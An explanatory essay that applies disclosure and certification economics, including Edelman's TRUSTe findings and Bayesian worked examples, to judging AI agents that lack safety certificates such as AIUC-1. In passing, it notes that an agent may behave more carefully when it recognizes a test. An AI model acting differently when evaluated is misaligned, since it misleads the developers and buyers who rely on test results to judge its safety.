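*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say as little as they like but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers can infer that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a seller who says nothing has an empty box. Buyers always assume the lowest number that fits the statement, so the seller does best to state the true number.

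Economists such as Asseyer and Weksler call this unraveling, and it is easier to see with several sellers. Suppose five companies have customer-service agents that would score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a reliable leak test. If none of them publishes a score, buyers assume the average, 3. The company with a 5 publishes to stand out, and the average of the silent companies falls to 2.5. Now the company with a 4 has a reason to publish, then the one with a 3, and so on. In the end only the company with a 1 is silent, and buyers can infer its score from its silence.

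Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best response, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", is to assume that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavorable. The salesman then discloses everything.

These results hold only if buyers can check the seller's statement cheaply, and the seller knows the quality and can communicate it at no cost. Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to detect when information is missing.

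The shop's situation differs on every count. It may never find out that the agent leaked an address. The software company may not know its own leak rate, especially if the agent is more careful when it recognizes a test. When the shop sees no certificate, it usually can't tell whether the company failed an assessment, never applied or couldn't afford one.

The cost of proof alone changes the result a good deal. Suppose buyers pay $10,000 for each point of the score, so the best of the five agents sells for $50,000 and the worst for $10,000. Each company can prove its score but must pay for the proof.

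| Cost of proving the score | Companies that stay silent | Average score of the silent companies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The one with a 1 | 1 |
| $12,000 | Those with a 1, 2 or 3 | 2 |
| $25,000 | All five | 3 |

In the second row, the company with a 3 could prove it and sell for $30,000, but would keep only $18,000 after paying for the proof. It does better by staying silent and selling for $20,000, the average value of the three silent agents. In the third row even the best company stays silent, and a buyer who assumed the worst would value its agent at a fifth of its true value. Grossman considers an extreme version of this case, in which the proof costs more than the difference in value between the best product and the worst, so every seller looks the same to buyers.

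### What people make of silence

Real buyers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where one player could disclose private information to another. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders withheld, at least until they had repeated feedback.

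A shop that buys one agent every few years gets little such feedback, so a company with something to hide could reasonably expect to get away with saying nothing.

However, the experiment does not show that the shop should assume the worst. It tested the theory with senders who had something to disclose, whereas a company without a certificate may simply not have paid for an assessment. Judging senders generously was a mistake in the game, but it may be roughly right in a market where few companies apply for certificates.

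### Why a certifier may reveal very little

So far we have assumed that the certifier reports true scores, but a real certifier also chooses what to publish. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a certifier with no competitors and found that, in a certain class of markets, it does best to reveal only whether quality is above some minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the value the trade creates.

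Suppose one certifier charges the same fee to any of the five companies that hires it, and assume for simplicity that building and testing an agent costs nothing.

If the certifier publishes exact scores, it can earn at most $45,000, by charging a $15,000 fee that the companies with a 3, 4 or 5 will pay. The company with a 3 sells for $30,000 and keeps $15,000 after the fee, the same as it would get by going uncertified like the two weakest companies. A higher fee would drive it away, and a lower one would not bring in enough new clients to make up for the lost revenue.

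Now suppose the certifier gives all five agents the same certificate, and buyers assume any agent without one is the worst. A certified agent sells for the average value of $30,000 and an uncertified one for $10,000, so every company, including the one with the worst agent, will pay up to $20,000 for the certificate. The certifier earns $100,000, and buyers learn nothing about which agent leaks.

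In this example, the buyers' suspicion makes the worthless certificate valuable. A bank or government that automatically rejected every uncertified agent would give a certifier the same kind of power.

Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. In the bond-rating studies, more competition went with less accurate ratings. Both findings can be true, because competition could lead certifiers to publish more while making what they publish less accurate.

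*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that an uninformative certificate has an advantage, since nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that gives everyone the same result. It also identifies a limit to Lizzeri's argument, which is that when sellers can choose how good to make the product, a certifier has to reveal some information to give them a reason to invest in quality. AI developers make that choice all the time, so a certifier that wanted better agents would have to publish more than the fact that an agent passed.

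Pass-or-fail labels are common. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory award products pass-or-fail labels and typically keep the exact test results confidential. The voluntary US Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label on large appliances shows how much energy the appliance uses and the expected cost. This fits Lizzeri's theory, though shoppers may just find a single mark easier to use.

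### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

A certificate can even be a bad sign. TRUSTe was the best-known seller of privacy seals for company websites. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. An earlier version, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), gives the counts for about half a million popular sites.

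| | With a TRUSTe seal | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The judgments came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated system visited the sites. It gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. Giving an address to one certified site, which offered free gifts, led to 485 emails a week.

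Edelman discloses that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The finding held up in several checks, including a comparison limited to sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which could fail the tests in more ways than other sites. A more serious problem is that SiteAdvisor measured practices TRUSTe made no promises about. A site could flood its users with email and still follow TRUSTe's rules on privacy policies. Edelman replies that users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice, and many buyers will probably read an AI certificate just as broadly.

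TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding and called its process rigorous. It said that 12 percent of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first.

The first figure doesn't help TRUSTe much. If the 924 certified sites were the 88 percent who passed, there were about 1,050 applicants and 126 rejections. If every rejected site was untrustworthy, then adding the 50 untrustworthy sites that were certified makes 176, or 17 percent of applicants. That is nearly seven times the share among sites without a seal. So either TRUSTe attracted unusually untrustworthy applicants or its review rejected the wrong sites. The calculation is rough, because the 12 percent rejection rate is an average and may not apply to these sites.

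The second figure is a better defense. TRUSTe may have improved the sites it certified while still attracting worse sites than average. But a customer choosing between two sites wants to know which is safer now, and the improvement was evidently too small to make up for the difference in applicants.

Economists call this adverse selection, in which the worst sellers are the most eager to take part. A site with a doubtful reputation had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants reported about themselves. By Edelman's account, TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change anything.

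The problem also got worse over time. Edelman took old lists of members and looked up how the sites behaved later. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. That share is lower than the one in the table, presumably because the list included many less popular sites. Edelman suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and less reputable companies could then profit from it because users were slow to learn. Buyers should therefore be careful about judging a new AI certificate by the well-known companies that get it first.

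BBBOnLine's stricter seal did better. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Three of its 287 certified sites, about 1 percent, were untrustworthy, although the advantage was not statistically significant when Edelman controlled for other differences. The program had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones, apparently because so few sites had joined.

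### Working out the discount

All of this fits into one calculation. It needs five numbers:

- *b*, the share of systems that are stable, before anyone looks at certificates
- *a*ₛ and *a*ᵤ, the shares of stable and unstable developers that apply
- *p*ₛ and *p*ᵤ, the shares of stable and unstable applicants that pass

A stable system has a certificate if its developer applies and the system passes, so the share of stable systems with a certificate is *a*ₛ × *p*ₛ. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives the chance that a certified system is stable:

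*b* × *a*ₛ × *p*ₛ ÷ [*b* × *a*ₛ × *p*ₛ + (1 − *b*) × *a*ᵤ × *p*ᵤ]

For a system without a certificate, the chance is:

*b* × (1 − *a*ₛ × *p*ₛ) ÷ [*b* × (1 − *a*ₛ × *p*ₛ) + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *a*ᵤ × *p*ᵤ)]

Suppose half of all systems are stable, and a verifier passes 90 percent of stable applicants and 20 percent of unstable ones. If stable and unstable developers are equally likely to apply, the application rate cancels out of the first formula. Of all applicants, 45 percent (0.5 × 0.9) are stable and pass, and 10 percent (0.5 × 0.2) are unstable and pass. The certificate therefore raises the buyer's belief that the system is stable from 50 percent to 82 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.55).

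If a careless verifier passes 70 percent of unstable applicants, the share of all applicants that are unstable and pass rises to 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The chance that a certified system is stable is then 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or 56 percent. This certificate is almost worthless, even though the verifier still passes stable systems more often than unstable ones.

The application rate doesn't cancel out when the certificate is missing. Half of the systems are stable, so *b* and 1 − *b* are equal and do cancel. The next table uses the better verifier again, with its 20 percent false-pass rate.

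| Developers that apply | Stable systems without a certificate | Unstable systems without a certificate | Chance that an uncertified system is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73 | 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.94 | 0.73 ÷ 1.67 = 44% |
| 90% | 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 | 0.19 ÷ 1.01 = 19% |

The verifier is equally good in both rows. When few developers apply, most uncertified systems were never submitted, so a missing certificate lowers belief in the claim by only six points. When nearly all apply, an uncertified system has probably failed, and belief falls by 31 points.

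In the last case, which resembles TRUSTe, 30 percent of stable developers and 60 percent of unstable ones apply to the verifier with the 70 percent false-pass rate. Unstable developers apply more often because they need the reassurance more.

1. Among stable systems, 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 have a certificate and 0.73 do not.
2. Among unstable systems, 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 have a certificate and 0.58 do not.
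3. A certified system is stable with probability 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.42), or 39 percent.
4. An uncertified system is stable with probability 0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.58), or 56 percent.

A buyer who knew these figures would do better to choose a system without a certificate. A stricter verifier would correct much of this problem. If it passed only 20 percent of unstable applicants, certified systems would be stable 69 percent of the time and uncertified ones 45 percent, even though developers of unstable systems were still the most eager to apply.

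### The rule

The right discount therefore depends on how many developers apply, which ones apply, and how often verifiers err. A buyer who prefers odds to percentages can combine all three in one number. The odds that a system is stable are the chance that it is divided by the chance that it isn't, and a missing certificate multiplies them by:

(1 − *a*ₛ × *p*ₛ) ÷ (1 − *a*ᵤ × *p*ᵤ)

This factor is 0.78 when 30 percent of developers apply to the better verifier and 0.23 when 90 percent do. In the case that resembles TRUSTe, it is 1.26, so the lack of a certificate counts slightly in the claim's favor.

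Edelman derives that a certificate is a good sign only if trustworthy parties are more likely to hold one than untrustworthy parties, counting both applicants and non-applicants. TRUSTe's seal was a bad sign, since 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones. But seals were so rare that lacking one barely changed the odds that a site was trustworthy, multiplying them by about 1.002.

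The discount should also apply only to what the certificate would have covered. If no available scheme tests 300-message conversations, a missing certificate is no evidence about drift in conversations that long, and the shop should doubt the promise about them equally for certified and uncertified agents. A California judge deciding how much weight to give an audit as evidence would need to ask much the same questions.

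### AI agents in late 2026

AI certificates are still rare. Fieldguide, which makes AI software for auditors, got its AIUC-1 certificate in May and said it was the first AI platform in its field to do so (Bramwell, 2026, *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification*). No other platform in that field had one at the time, so a buyer could hardly have discounted a competitor's claims for lacking one.

A buyer can't easily find out what share of developers apply. The Cloud Security Alliance's register lists organizations with an AIUC-1 certificate, but the buyer also needs to know how many comparable agents are on sale and how many developers tried and failed. If 5 percent apply, then with the better verifier, 95.5 percent of stable systems and 99 percent of unstable ones would have no certificate. The chance that an uncertified system is stable would be 49 percent, a difference of one point that the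 shop could ignore.

It is also unclear which developers apply. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the clearest reason for a company to seek the certificate would be that buyers ask for it. If so, early applicants differ from other companies mainly in who their customers are. This is better than adverse selection, but a company selling to small shops may then lack a certificate for reasons unrelated to its agent.

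The discount will grow if certificates become normal, possibly earlier in some markets than in others. If nine out of ten companies that sell agents to large banks were certified, the banks would have reason to ask why the tenth was not. A public promise has a similar effect. If one of the six companies behind the White House accord had announced no auditor by February, its silence would be quite informative, because it had promised to hire one by the end of December and can afford to. However, the audit would mainly cover the company's safety controls, so its absence would be weaker evidence about how the company's models behave.

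### Small developers and open weights

A fixed fee is harder on a small company. If an assessment costs $50,000 including preparation, a developer with 500 customers pays $100 per customer and one with 20 pays $2,500. Audits of frontier developers cost far more.

A buyer who applies the same discount to every developer will discount small developers' claims too much and large developers' claims too little. In this invented market, half the developers are small, and the verifier has a 20 percent false-pass rate. Stable and unstable developers of the same size are equally likely to apply for a certificate.

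| Group | Share that applies | Chance that an uncertified system is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Small developers | 2% | 50% |
| Large developers | 60% | 34% |
| Both, if the buyer ignores size | 31% | 43% |

The buyer who ignores size discounts the claims of small uncertified developers by about seven points, when they deserve almost no discount, and discounts those of large ones by nine points too little. It is better to compare a developer with others of similar size that sell to similar customers.

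However careful the developer of an open-weight model was, it could not honestly attest that every system others build with the model will stay safe. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, write new instructions for it or remove its filters.

Nobody in this position applies for a certificate, so *a*ₛ and *a*ᵤ are both zero in the formula and the factor is exactly 1. The missing certificate should therefore not lower the shop's belief. The model could still be unsafe, but any other reasons the shop has for doubt, such as how easily an attacker can remove the safeguards from a copy, belong in the starting estimate *b*.

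The open-weight developer can still publish a test report on one setup that includes the exact instructions and settings. The company that builds and runs the shop's agent can seek a certificate for the whole system, whether the model inside it is open or closed. If the company doesn't seek one, the shop should compare it with other companies that run agents, not with the model's developer.

### Other evidence that can replace a certificate

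For now, most companies that want buyers to believe them will have to offer something other than a certificate, starting with their own test results. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, found that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones at the time. But it considered internal evaluations unlikely to be enough, partly because companies may judge themselves more leniently.

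Selective reporting is a particular risk, because a company can run 40 tests and publish only the ten best. If it publishes the list of planned tests before running them, customers can see which results are missing. Milgrom's argument then starts to apply, and the company has a good reason to publish the other 30.

Open replication is stronger evidence because outsiders repeat the tests. It is easiest with open weights, since anyone can download the model and run the same prompts with the same settings. If outsiders choose which models to test, it also avoids the problem of who applies. Suppose 90 percent of stable systems and 40 percent of unstable ones would pass a replication. A pass then multiplies the odds of stability by 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. This raises the uncertified system's chance of being stable from 44 to 64 percent, so a moderately good replication can more than make up for a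 missing certificate.

Outsiders usually test the model, but the shop depends on the whole agent. If the product is closed, the shop can at least run its own trial with fictional customers.

Incident records show what happened outside the laboratory. NTIA recommended that audits check whether a developer contributes adequately to a database of harmful incidents. Edelman suggested that regulators could publish complaints about certified websites, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines.

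Suppose one software company reports four leaks after checking a random sample of 200,000 conversations, and another reports none because no customer complained. The first company looks worse but has given buyers far more reason to trust it. If buyers punish it for its honesty, other companies will stop looking for leaks. A useful record of leaks therefore states how many conversations the company checked and how it chose them.

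A warranty can help when the buyer can't judge the evidence. Grossman argues that a seller who can't cheaply prove a product's quality can promise to pay if it fails. Suppose the agent is worth $100,000 to the shop in a year without a leak and $40,000 in a year with one. A full warranty would pay the shop the $60,000 difference in a year with a leak. On average, this would cost the company selling the agent $600 a year if the agent has a 1 percent chance of leaking, and $12,000 if it has a 20 percent chance.

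In Grossman's model, good and bad sellers both offer the full warranty. The buyer never learns which kind of seller it is dealing with, but is equally well off either way. If a seller offers less, the buyer should suspect that the seller expects to gain from the buyer's ignorance.

A warranty works for failures that both sides can see, such as a car breaking down, but not for leaks that nobody notices. Grossman also assumes that the buyer can't affect the chance of failure, but the shop might loosen the agent's instructions and then claim the payment. A warranty to the shop doesn't help a customer whose address leaked unless the contract includes her. Even so, an offer to pay for failures is worth more than a seal whose issuer accepts no responsibility. TRUSTe's terms, for example, prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

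A small company might not have $60,000 when the shop claims it, so the shop may want an insurer to back the promise. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that insurance can serve as an audit because an underwriter puts a price on the risk of jailbreaks and data leaks. Neely advises company leaders to ask who underwrites an agent and what the policy excludes. Neely reports that AIUC had raised $40 million but offers no evidence that insurers can price these risks accurately.

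An insurance policy's price is more useful than the fact that the policy exists. If an insurer charges $3,000 for $60,000 of cover and expects to make a profit, it presumably puts the chance of a full claim below 5 percent. A company might still call its agent "insured" when the premium is high. Insurers also have few past losses to learn from, and a policy that excludes attacks through uploaded documents would not cover the fraudster's receipt.

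The shop can combine evidence by multiplying the odds, as long as each piece is independent. An AIUC-1 certificate and an AIUC insurance policy may both rest on the same attacks by the same testers. If the shop found the earlier replication in both a test report and an insurance file and counted it twice, it would raise its belief from 44 to 80 percent, when the evidence supports only 64 percent.
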